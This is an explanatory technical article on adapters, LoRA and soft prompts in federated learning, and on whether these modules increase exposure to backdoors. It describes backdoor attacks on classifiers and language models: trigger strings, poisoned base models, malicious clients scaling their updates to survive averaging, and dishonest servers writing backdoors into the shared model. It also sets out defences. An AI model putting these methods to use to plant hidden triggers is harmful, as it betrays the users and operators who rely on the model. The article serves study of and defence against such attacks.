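# Adapters and prompt tuning in federated learning, and their exposure to backdoors

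## Federated learning, foundation models and backdoors

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data held by separate clients, such as phones or hospitals, without the data leaving them. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model.

The shared model may be a foundation model, a large network that a company or laboratory has trained on broad data and that others adapt to their own tasks. Clients then usually freeze this base model and train only a small module attached to it, a practice known as parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). PEFT uses less memory and network traffic than full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Some researchers have argued that it also leaves a model more exposed to backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants and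 can later trigger. That claim covers two rather different situations, and the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

### One round of federated averaging

The term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), come from a team at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced them in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phone keyboards in mind, where the useful training text is everything a person types, including passwords. Security papers still assume FedAvg by default.

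Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ starts from $w_t$, trains on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and ends up with slightly different weights $w_{t+1}^k$. It sends these back, or just the difference from $w_t$, which comes to the same thing. The server then takes a weighted average:

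$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The fraction is the client's share of all the examples in that round. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their weights are multiplied by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The server never sees the examples, so it has to accept the $n_k$ each client reports. Some later experiments count every selected client equally, including those in *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2025), a study of backdoors in federated fine-tuning.

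Averaging the weights of neural networks can, surprisingly, produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their weights. The average performed badly when the two models had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. In FedAvg, every client in a round starts from the same weights, $w_t$.

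Doing more training on each client per round reduces the number of rounds needed. In the researchers' experiment, a small image network took 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on handwritten digits when each client computed a single gradient per round, and 20 rounds when each client made five passes over its data in small batches.

### Clients whose data differ

Those 20 rounds came from an easy case. McMahan and colleagues had shuffled the digits before dividing them among clients, so every client held a representative sample of the whole. Such data are called IID, short for independent and identically distributed. Real clients' data are usually non-IID, meaning that the distribution differs from client to client, because one person's photographs or messages are not a random sample of everybody's. To imitate a severe case, the researchers sorted the images by digit and gave each of 100 clients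 two slices, so most clients had images of only two digits. The same network with the same settings then needed 229 rounds.

Non-IID data affect security as well as speed. A client that holds only threes and eights will push the weights in a direction that few others share, and to the server this honest but unusual update can look much like a malicious one. A server that rejects every unusual update will therefore lose honest ones too. In the defence *FedSurrogate* (2026), the server keeps a flagged client in the round and replaces only the layers where the suspicious signal concentrates, copying them from a similar client that it trusts. Excluding the client would shrink the effective sample, and replacing its whole model would discard what it had legitimately learned.

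### Why large models fit badly

McMahan and colleagues expected clients to upload at 1 MB per second or less, while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The largest model they tested had 4.95 million weights, or about 20 MB at four bytes per weight, which takes 20 seconds to upload at 1 MB per second. A language model with seven billion weights, which is small by present standards, takes up 14 GB even at two bytes per weight. Uploading it at the same speed takes nearly four hours, and the client has to repeat this in every round it joins. A connection ten times faster reduces the upload to 23 minutes, which is still long for a phone.

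Memory is the other obstacle. A device must hold a model's weights in memory to run it. To fine-tune all the weights, the device must also store a gradient for each one and, with the usual optimisers, one or two running averages per weight. Full fine-tuning therefore takes several times as much memory as running the model.

Freezing the base model eases both problems. The client downloads the base once, computes gradients and running averages only for the module, and sends only the module. The client still has to store the frozen weights and run its data through them, so memory use falls less than traffic does.

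### Backdoors, and the two numbers that describe them

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought backdoors into the study of neural networks. Its best-known example is a classifier for American street signs that worked normally except when a stop sign had a particular sticker on it, which made the model classify the sign as a speed limit. The sticker is the trigger, the chosen pattern in the input, and the speed limit is the target, the output that the attacker wants. With a yellow Post-it note as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. Backdoors are therefore hard to find, because a buyer who tests the model on ordinary images sees nothing wrong.

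Backdoors work the same way in text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews that a model must classify as positive or negative. Their triggers were rare strings such as "cf", and their target label was "positive". The model gave one sentence, which complained of a lifeless film about a heinous man, a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting "cf" raised that probability to 100%.

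Two measurements summarise such an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that produce the target}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

Kurita and colleagues call the attack success rate (ASR) the label flip rate, and they compute it only on reviews that were originally negative. Their unpoisoned model had a clean accuracy of 92.9% and an ASR of 4.2%. One of their poisoned models had an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of 93.1%, so clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

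The 4.2% should be compared with a clean model's normal error rate, not with zero, because a clean model also misreads some negative reviews as positive, with or without "cf". ASR also depends on the choice of test inputs. If the triggered set included positive reviews, a clean model would score around 50% just by classifying them correctly.

Some triggers occur naturally in the input, so the attacker doesn't have to alter it. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) built image classifiers that gave the wrong label when a picture contained a natural feature, such as a racing stripe on a car. Some attacks on chat models use no trigger and aim to make the model comply with harmful requests in general. For those attacks, ASR means the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

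### Three points of entry

**A poisoned base model.** Gu and colleagues described a user who downloads a backdoored network from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. Kurita and colleagues gave the language-model version of this attack its usual name, weight poisoning. The attacker tampers with a model's weights and publishes them, perhaps as a copy of a well-known model or as one specialised for some field, and has no control after that. The victim fine-tunes the model on clean data, and the attacker hopes the backdoor will survive. Sometimes it survives even full fine-tuning, as in the 100% result above, which comes from a model whose weights were all fine-tuned on clean data.

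In a federated system, a compromised base model affects every client, since all clients receive the same base. This can happen even if the server is honest. In the threat model (the statement of what an attacker can do) of *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023), the server takes a language model from an open-source platform without knowing that someone has compromised it. Unlike in ordinary weight poisoning, the compromised model generates synthetic training data, some of it carrying the trigger and a false label, and the clients' own models learn the backdoor from those data. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a similar attack, in which the client models contain the backdoor before the first round and the attacker never has to take part in the training.

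In a **malicious client** attack, the base model is clean and a participant inserts the backdoor during training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues first showed how effective this can be. Their attacker fully controls one or a few clients, including their data, training procedure and the weights they return to the server, but has no influence on honest clients or on the averaging.

Averaging weakens a backdoor. With ten equal clients, one attacker's change enters the shared model at a tenth of its size, and honest training in later rounds weakens it further. But an attacker can counter this by altering the update itself, not just the training data. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who altered updates needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while one who could only poison training data needed 400.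 In the extreme case, a single attacker selected in a single round brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. The server may be unable to detect the attack, because many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates and hides each client's contribution.

Those figures are from 2018, and experimenters now commonly cap the size of each update before averaging, as Vuillod and colleagues do in all their runs. The threat model has changed less. *FAROS* (2026), a recent defence, still assumes malicious clients who can alter what they send, an honest server, and an honest majority among the clients in each round.

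**A dishonest server.** In *Sniper Backdoor* (2022), the server sends a backdoored model to one chosen client and clean models to the rest. In *DABS* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023), the server writes a backdoor directly into the model that all clients receive. In a simulation with 100 clients training an image classifier, ten per round, this attack reached an ASR of 100% on both IID and non-IID data, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. A single client that poisoned its own data reached an ASR of only 0.02% by the end of the non-IID case. The gap is unsurprising, since nothing dilutes what the server writes. Rules for filtering client updates don't help, because the server applies them.

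All of this is laboratory work. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, covers both malicious federated clients and poisoned models from suppliers. But NIST says poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real incidents it lists involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of which was a federated system.

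### Two questions about small modules

The main study behind the claim that PEFT increases exposure to backdoors concerns poisoned base models. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) assume that a third party has already put a backdoor into the pre-trained model. When a user adapts that model on clean data, the backdoor survives more often if the user trains a small module than if the user trains every weight. The experiments involve no clients, rounds or averaging. The result probably carries over to federated systems that start from a poisoned base model, because their clients freeze the same weights. But the study does not test what a malicious client can do to a clean base model, which is the subject of many papers on federated backdoors, including those by Bagdasaryan and Vuillod and their colleagues.

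So there are two questions to answer:

1. When the base model already contains a backdoor, does training only a small module make the backdoor harder to remove?
2. When the base model is clean, does a small module make it easier for a malicious client to insert a new backdoor?

A dishonest server falls outside both. It can freely alter the base model or the module, so the module's size hardly limits it.

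There is a simple reason to expect a backdoor in a poisoned base model to survive clean training. Clean training cannot change the frozen weights that contain the backdoor, so the module can at most learn to counteract them. The case of a malicious client is less clear. Freezing also restricts the attacker, who has to fit the backdoor into the same few trainable parameters that honest clients use for the real task. That might make the backdoor harder to learn. Once it is learned, honest training might overwrite it quickly or barely affect it, and it is hard to predict which.

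## How adapters, low-rank updates and soft prompts change a frozen model

Where a module sits in the frozen model and what it can change there partly determine whether clean training can counteract a backdoor and whether an attacker can insert a new one. Researchers designed the common modules for the transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, three weight matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more the second token's value contributes to the first token's vector. The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. A module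 adds something at one or more points in this process.

### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted two small networks into every layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. Each takes in a token's vector $h$, of width $d$, and puts out

$$h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

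The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the $d$ numbers to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $d$. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to $d$ numbers. The narrow middle is called the bottleneck. Because the formula adds the result to $h$, the adapter only has to learn a correction.

Training starts with both matrices close to zero, so at first $h$ passes through almost unchanged and the model behaves like the base model. Houlsby and colleagues found that a model could fail to train if the adapters started too far from this state. They also trained the layer normalisation parameters (which rescale the vectors) and a final classifier, so the model was not strictly frozen, as is true in many PEFT papers.

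### Low-rank updates

Adapters slow a model down because each one can run only after the part before it has finished. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) measured this delay on a version of the language model GPT-2 and found that it was 2 to 3% with large batches of text, but 20 to 30% with one short input at a time. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds no delay once training is over.

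LoRA works on a weight matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. Full fine-tuning would add a change $\Delta W$ of the same size as $W$. LoRA writes that change as a product of two thin matrices and trains only those:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, often between 1 and 64. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and works much like a learning rate. (Some papers write the product as $AB$.)

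At the start $A$ is random and $B$ is zero, so $BA$ is zero and training begins exactly from the base model. Both factors could not start at zero. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, the gradients of the two factors are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, g\,(Ax)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^{\top} g\, x^{\top}$$

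The gradient of each low-rank factor, $A$ or $B$, contains the other factor. If $B$ starts at zero, the first step changes only $B$, and $A$ begins to change after that. If both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither factor would ever change.

After training, the user can compute $W'$ once and store it in place of $W$, so LoRA adds no delay at inference. Subtracting the low-rank product from $W'$ recovers the base model. The user can't fold an adapter into a neighbouring matrix in the same way, because the adapter has a nonlinear step in the middle.

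Hu and colleagues expected a small rank to be enough because earlier work had found that fine-tuning needs only a few independent directions of change. When they used LoRA to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to turn English questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1, 73.8% at rank 8 and 73.5% at rank 64. They did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task. For example, adapting a model to a language it had not seen in pre-training might need a far larger rank.

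### Soft prompts at the input

An ordinary prompt is text placed before the input, and the model turns it into vectors from a fixed vocabulary. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped the text and trained the vectors directly. If the input has $n$ tokens, its vectors form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows. The method puts $p$ trainable rows $P$ before them and feeds the model

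$$[P; X]$$

with $p + n$ rows. Training changes only $P$. The vectors don't have to match any word. There is also no neutral starting value like LoRA's zero, because any extra vector draws some attention. Lester and colleagues got the best results on smaller models by starting from the vectors of the possible answers, such as the names of the classes.

On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, soft prompts did clearly worse than full fine-tuning on small versions of the language model T5 and caught up only at the largest size, 11 billion weights. At that size, a soft prompt with a single trainable vector gave strong results. Most smaller versions needed more than one vector, but using more than 20 improved results only slightly.

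P-tuning, introduced in *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), is similar but differs in two ways. The trainable vectors can go between parts of the input as well as before it, and an auxiliary network generates them during training, which makes them depend on one another. After training, the user discards that network and keeps the vectors. The researchers froze the model for a test of factual recall, in which it had to complete sentences such as one about Dante's birthplace. On SuperGLUE, however, they trained the model's weights along with the prompt, so those scores are not evidence about frozen models.

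The auxiliary network used in P-tuning can be much larger than the prompt it produces. In *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) trained 100 prompt vectors for Llama 3 8B with and without this network. P-tuning had 53.1 million trainable parameters and the plain soft prompt had 409,600, although both leave 100 vectors when training ends.

### Trainable vectors at every layer

A soft prompt at the input affects the output only through the frozen layers above it, while P-tuning v2 gives every layer its own trainable vectors. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *P-Tuning v2* as an adapted form of the earlier prefix tuning. Prefix tuning places trainable vectors directly before the keys and values in each layer's attention mechanism, according to the survey *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (2024).

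The extra vectors in P-tuning v2 made a large difference on small models. With RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, full fine-tuning scored 86.9% on a set of yes-or-no questions, P-tuning v2 scored 84.8%, and a prompt at the input scored 62.3%. On a model with 10 billion weights, the three methods were within 0.1 points of one another. The gap was wider when RoBERTa-large had to find the answer to a question in a passage. The input prompt got a word-overlap score of 12.0 out of 100, compared with 94.4 for P-tuning v2 and 94.6 for full fine-tuning.

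The vectors' depth mattered as well as their number. Liu and colleagues added the same number of vectors to either early or late layers, and late layers always gave better results. On one task, adding vectors to only the last 8 of 24 layers worked nearly as well as adding them to all 24.

### Scaling vectors

The method (IA)³, which *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced, only multiplies numbers that the model already computes. Each layer gets three trainable vectors: $l_k$ for the keys, $l_v$ for the values and $l_{ff}$ for the middle of the feed-forward part. The attention part becomes

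$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(l_k \odot K^{\top})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(l_v \odot V)$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, and $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its own number. Softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. The feed-forward part becomes $(l_{ff} \odot \gamma(W_1x))W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are its frozen matrices and $\gamma$ is its nonlinear function. All three vectors start as ones, so the base model is unchanged at first. Since $l \odot Wx = (l \odot W)x$, the user can merge them into the weights after training, as with LoRA.

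(IA)³ was the only one of ten PEFT methods to beat full fine-tuning in tests on a model of three billion weights, with 20 to 70 training examples per task. Full fine-tuning is a weaker baseline than usual with so few examples.

### Counting the parameters

The example base model here is Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 6.74 billion weights and 32 layers. Its width is 4,096, and the middle of its feed-forward part is 11,008 wide.

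| Module | Arithmetic | Trainable parameters | Share of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors at the input | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 | 0.001% |
| (IA)³ | 32 × (4,096 + 4,096 + 11,008) | 614,400 | 0.009% |
| LoRA, rank 8, on query and value matrices | 32 × 2 × (2 × 8 × 4,096) | 4,194,304 | 0.06% |
| 20 key and 20 value vectors at every layer | 32 × 2 × 20 × 4,096 | 5,242,880 | 0.08% |
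| Two adapters per layer, middle width 64 | 32 × 2 × (2 × 64 × 4,096 + 4,096 + 64) | 33,820,672 | 0.50% |

In the LoRA row, $B$ and $A$ each have 8 × 4,096 numbers, and every layer has two such pairs. In the adapter row, the last two terms are biases, constants that the adapter adds after each multiplication. The counts exclude any classifier that a client trains on top of the model.

The adapters have over 400 times as many parameters as the soft prompt, so a client sends roughly that many times more data in each round. The order in the table partly reflects the settings. LoRA's parameter count grows in proportion to its rank, so at rank 1 the same LoRA would have 524,288 parameters, fewer than (IA)³. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts about 131,000 LoRA parameters at rank 16 for one matrix of this width, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

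### What each module can alter

A soft prompt changes no weights. It gives the frozen weights something more to attend to. Suppose that one layer's attention part would have given a token the output $o$, and that $p$ trainable vectors now stand before the input. The output becomes

$$o' = (1-a)\,o + \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j v_j, \qquad a = \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the attention that the token pays to trainable vector $j$, and $v_j$ is that vector's value. Attention weights sum to one, so whatever goes to the prompt comes off the input tokens in equal proportion. If a token had split its attention 0.75 to 0.25 between two words and the prompt now takes 0.2, the split becomes 0.6 to 0.2. The ratio is still three to one. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) uses this decomposition to explain why such vectors lose influence when the input is much longer than the prompt.

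For given queries and keys, a prefix does not change the ratio of attention weights between input tokens within a layer. It does change the layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so later layers compute different queries and keys. The fixed ratio is therefore compatible with the experiments in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, in which the attention pattern changed considerably. The paper disputes some researchers' conclusion that a prefix cannot change the pattern at all.

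Trained soft prompts also don't always do what is possible in theory. Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* that, in a one-layer model, a prompt can direct attention to the relevant tokens in an input and away from the rest. But *All You Need is One* (2025) found that trained prompt vectors in the language model T5-Base mostly attended to one another and interacted little with the input.

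Soft prompts cannot always fully adapt a frozen model to a new task, even a simple one. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a network had learned to predict flips of coins that could have any bias. The new task was to predict flips of coins that had one of two particular biases. Soft prompts improved the predictions but could not make them optimal. A prefix works roughly like earlier flips of the same coin, and more flips narrow the network's estimate around one bias rather than two. Fine-tuning the weights can overcome this limit because it can change how the network forms its estimate.

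LoRA changes the effective weights in only a few directions. At rank 8, $A$ reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to eight, and $B$ computes the whole change to the output from those eight. $A$ maps 4,088 of the 4,096 input dimensions to zero, and the matrix handles that part of the input exactly as before. But training chooses the eight directions separately for each of the 64 matrices in the example, so the effect on the whole model can be far more complicated than "rank 8" suggests. LoRA on the query matrices can also change the three-to-one ratio directly, within the same layer.

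An adapter changes the activations, the vectors passing through the model, at the point where it is inserted. Its correction to each token also passes through a narrow middle layer, 64 numbers wide in the example. But the nonlinear step lets it make a large correction for some inputs and almost none for others, which a single low-rank update to a matrix cannot do in the same way. An adapter processes one token's vector at a time, so its correction can depend on other words only if an attention layer has already brought information about them into that vector. (IA)³ is more restricted because it can strengthen, weaken or silence features the model already computes, but cannot combine them into new ones.

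### Accuracy compared with full fine-tuning

Belanec and colleagues note that users of language models now rarely choose a PEFT method other than LoRA or its variants. Early papers suggested that PEFT lost almost no accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. On GLUE, an older set of language tasks, Houlsby and colleagues reported an average score of 80.0 for adapters and 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3.

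Larger comparisons were less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises several. Across more than 100 tasks on T5-base, LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. On Llama 2 7B, LoRA of rank 16 or 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in both continued pre-training on raw text and instruction tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) also notes that LoRA has done worse than full fine-tuning on hard programming and mathematics tasks.

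Settings probably explain part of the difference. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from an AI company, found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning when the experimenters got a few details right and the dataset was of a typical size for adapting a finished model. Very large datasets exceeded what the LoRA module could store. One detail is the learning rate, the size of each training step. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, and people often forget to raise it. Another is the choice of which matrices to apply LoRA to. Applying it to the attention matrices alone works worse than applying it to all matrices, even with the same number of parameters.

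The most systematic recent comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning comes from a company that fine-tunes models for customers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four customers' datasets, with 5,000 examples each, and tuned the learning rate for both methods. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss on held-out examples in all 72 matched comparisons. But the margins were small, and LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

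That 98% measures loss, not task accuracy, and it comes from a large LoRA, with rank 64 on all the linear layers and 3.1 to 12.6% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. The rank-8 example in the table trains only 0.06%. Rank itself may not matter much, since halving it from 64 to 32 barely hurt performance. Leaving out the feed-forward matrices, as the example does, is more likely to hurt.

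Similar averages can hide differences in individual cases. In a small check, *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found a mean difference of only 0.04 percentage points between rank-32 LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the direction of the effect differed between the two methods in about a third of cases.

Soft prompts at the input do much worse than LoRA in current tests. Belanec and colleagues compared seven PEFT methods on Llama 3 8B across 27 datasets, without full fine-tuning as a baseline. LoRA averaged 80.1, (IA)³ 74.7, P-tuning 51.7 and plain soft prompts 50.0. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, soft prompts scored 23.6, while the model scored 62.2 before fine-tuning. The benchmark probably understates what a well-tuned prompt can do, because it used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method, whereas Lester and colleagues trained their prompts at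 0.3 with a different optimiser. But the developers of (IA)³ tried various settings for soft prompts and still could not get reasonable accuracy, and scores fluctuated widely during training, which suggests that soft prompts are hard to train as well as sensitive to their settings.

LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's weights differently, even when they reach the same accuracy. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) breaks the trained weight matrices down into their singular directions, the independent directions along which a matrix stretches its input. Matrices trained with LoRA contained strong new directions nearly at right angles to the pre-trained ones, and the researchers linked these to the model forgetting what it had learned before.

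## What clients send in each round, and how much they save

Federated PEFT uses the same rounds as FedAvg, but the server and clients exchange only the trained module, such as an adapter or prompt. This cuts traffic by a factor of hundreds or thousands. It saves much less memory and computing time. Accuracy depends partly on how much the clients' data differ.

### One round with a frozen base model

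The procedure is nearly the same in every study. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedPETuning*, have each client load the base model before training starts, while the server creates a starting module $\delta_0$. Round $t$ then goes as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them the current module $\delta_t$.
2. Each selected client $k$ attaches $\delta_t$ to its own copy of the base model.
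3. The client trains on its $n_k$ private examples, and only the module changes.
4. The client sends its new module, $\delta_{t+1}^k$, to the server.
5. The server combines the modules into $\delta_{t+1}$ with the FedAvg formula, using modules in place of full sets of weights.

For LoRA, averaging the clients' factors $B$ and $A$ separately does not give the average of their products $BA$. Clients that also train a classifier on top of the model send the classifier too.

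The server never resends the base model, so the averaging never touches a backdoor in it.

### From parameters to bytes

The rank-8 LoRA for Llama 2 7B has 4,194,304 parameters, which take up 8.4 MB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The full model's 6.74 billion weights take up 13.5 GB, about 1,600 times as much. The same calculation works for other modules. The upload times below assume 1 MB per second.

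| What the client sends | Size | Upload time | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 0.16 MB | 0.2 seconds | 82,000 |
| (IA)³ | 1.2 MB | 1.2 seconds | 11,000 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8.4 MB | 8.4 seconds | 1,600 |
| Two adapters per layer, width 64 | 68 MB | 68 seconds | 200 |
| All weights | 13.5 GB | 3 hours 45 minutes | 1 |

These figures are for one client in one direction, and each round's download is normally the same size as the upload. The LoRA figure is close to one from an actual system. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024) cites a case in which federated LoRA needed 0.058% of the communication of full fine-tuning, or about 1,700 times less.

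LoRA reduces what clients send by less when the model is smaller. A square weight matrix of width $d$ has $d^2$ weights, and its LoRA adapter of rank $r$ has $2rd$, so a client sends fewer values for that matrix by a factor of $d/(2r)$. At rank 8, the factor is 256 for a width of 4,096 but only 48 for a width of 768, which the small language models in the first federated experiments had.

The reduction factors also leave out the initial download of the base model. Suppose a client takes part in 100 rounds with the LoRA above. It downloads the 13.5 GB base model once, then sends and receives a total of 1.7 GB of modules, for about 15 GB of traffic. Full fine-tuning would take 2,700 GB, so LoRA cuts traffic by a factor of about 180. For a client that joins a single round, PEFT only halves the traffic, from 27 GB to 13.5 GB.

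Whether this matters depends on how often the same clients return. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *FedAdapter*, expect them to return often, because servers select devices that are charged and on wi-fi, which tend to be the same ones each time. The first download is also manageable for a small base model. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *PromptFL*, used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They estimated that a phone could download its 600 MB in 1.4 minutes on an average mobile connection. Sending a model of 100 million weights back and forth for 100 rounds would take nine hours.

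### What the client still has to compute and store

A client must run every training example through the whole base model, even if the model is frozen. This forward pass accounts for about a third of the computation in full fine-tuning. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly twice as much, and about half of that is for the gradients of the weights. PEFT skips that half for the frozen weights. The other half carries the error signal back through the layers as far as the lowest module. If there is a module in every layer, or a soft prompt at the input, the client saves only about a third of the computation.

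Cai and colleagues found that training adapters in every layer of the language model BERT cut the time per batch by 39%, from 1.86 to 1.14 seconds, on a Jetson TX2, a small computer with a graphics processor. Guo and colleagues estimated that training a prompt would take "almost none" of the computation of full fine-tuning, but in their tests it took about a third of the processor time that full fine-tuning did.

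Putting adapters only in the top layers lets the backward pass stop early. With adapters in the top 2 of BERT's 12 layers, the forward pass makes up 75% of the remaining computation. But the frozen lower layers always give the same output for the same example, so a client can store that output and reuse it in later rounds. In Cai and colleagues' tests, this made training 2.1 to 3.3 times faster.

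Sending less data does not always make training faster. At 1 MB per second, sending the full BERT model took up about 94% of the training time on the Jetson, so smaller messages helped a great deal. A Raspberry Pi, which has no comparable graphics processor, needed 18 seconds per batch, while the Jetson needed less than one. On the Pi, plain adapters in every layer reached the target accuracy more slowly than full fine-tuning, presumably because computation was the bottleneck and the adapters needed more training steps.

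Memory is a similar problem. According to *FedQuad* (2025), full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large takes about 25 GB and LoRA takes 17.4 GB, a reduction of only 30%. Of the 17.4 GB, 11.5 GB holds activations, which the client has to keep from the forward pass until it has computed the gradients. Most phones and similar devices have less than 16 GB in total. (The exact amount depends on the batch size and the length of the inputs.)

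A client that skips the backward pass doesn't need to store activations. In *FedBPT* (2023), clients search for a good prompt using only the model's outputs, but a search without gradients generally needs many forward passes.

### Accuracy in the first experiments

Five studies from 2022 compared federated PEFT with federated full fine-tuning. All used small models by present standards.

Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, on six language tasks from GLUE. Training lasted 100 rounds, apparently with 100 clients. In *FedPrompt*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022) trained a 20-vector soft prompt for BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Ten clients took part in all 20 rounds.

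In *Conquering the Communication Constraints to Enable Large Pre-Trained Models in Federated Learning*, Sun, Khalid and colleagues (2022) worked with images, using ViT-B, a transformer with 86 million weights, as their base model. Eight of 64 clients took part in each of 50 rounds. Guo and colleagues trained prompt vectors for CLIP on four image datasets and got similar accuracy with 16, 32 and 64 clients.

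| Study and base model | Module | Traffic reduction factor | Accuracy with module | Accuracy with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, RoBERTa-base | Adapters | 60 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| Same | LoRA | 141 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Same | Prefix tuning | 12 | 78.4 | 83.1 |
| *FedPrompt*, BERT | Soft prompt | 7,000 | 90.2 | 91.0 |
| Sun, Khalid and colleagues, ViT-B | Adapters | 370 | 87.7 | 91.7 |
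| Same | Prompt vectors at every layer | 500 | 89.8 | 91.7 |
| Guo and colleagues, CLIP | Soft prompt | Up to 110 | 94.7 | 93.1 |

The first three rows are averages over tasks. The *FedPrompt* row is for film-review sentiment with IID data, the only setting where that study ran full fine-tuning. The ViT-B rows are for CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) with non-IID data. The CLIP row is for Caltech101 (photographs of objects) with IID data.

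The six task scores that Zhang and colleagues list for full fine-tuning average 87.0, not 83.1, but the gaps between methods are almost the same with either average. In Guo and colleagues' study, the prompt had only 0.01 to 0.1% as many parameters as the fully trained model, which would imply at least a 1,000-fold reduction in traffic, not 110-fold.

Federation seems to cause much of the loss. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same modules on pooled data, adapters averaged 84.7 and LoRA 84.4, compared with 83.6 for full fine-tuning. Federated training lowered the averages by half a point for full fine-tuning, 2.3 points for adapters and 3.4 for LoRA. In a separate test with ten clients, each with about ten times as much data, LoRA matched full fine-tuning. With 1,000 clients it was 1.7 points behind. The two tests used different tasks, so the number of clients may not be the only reason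 for the difference.

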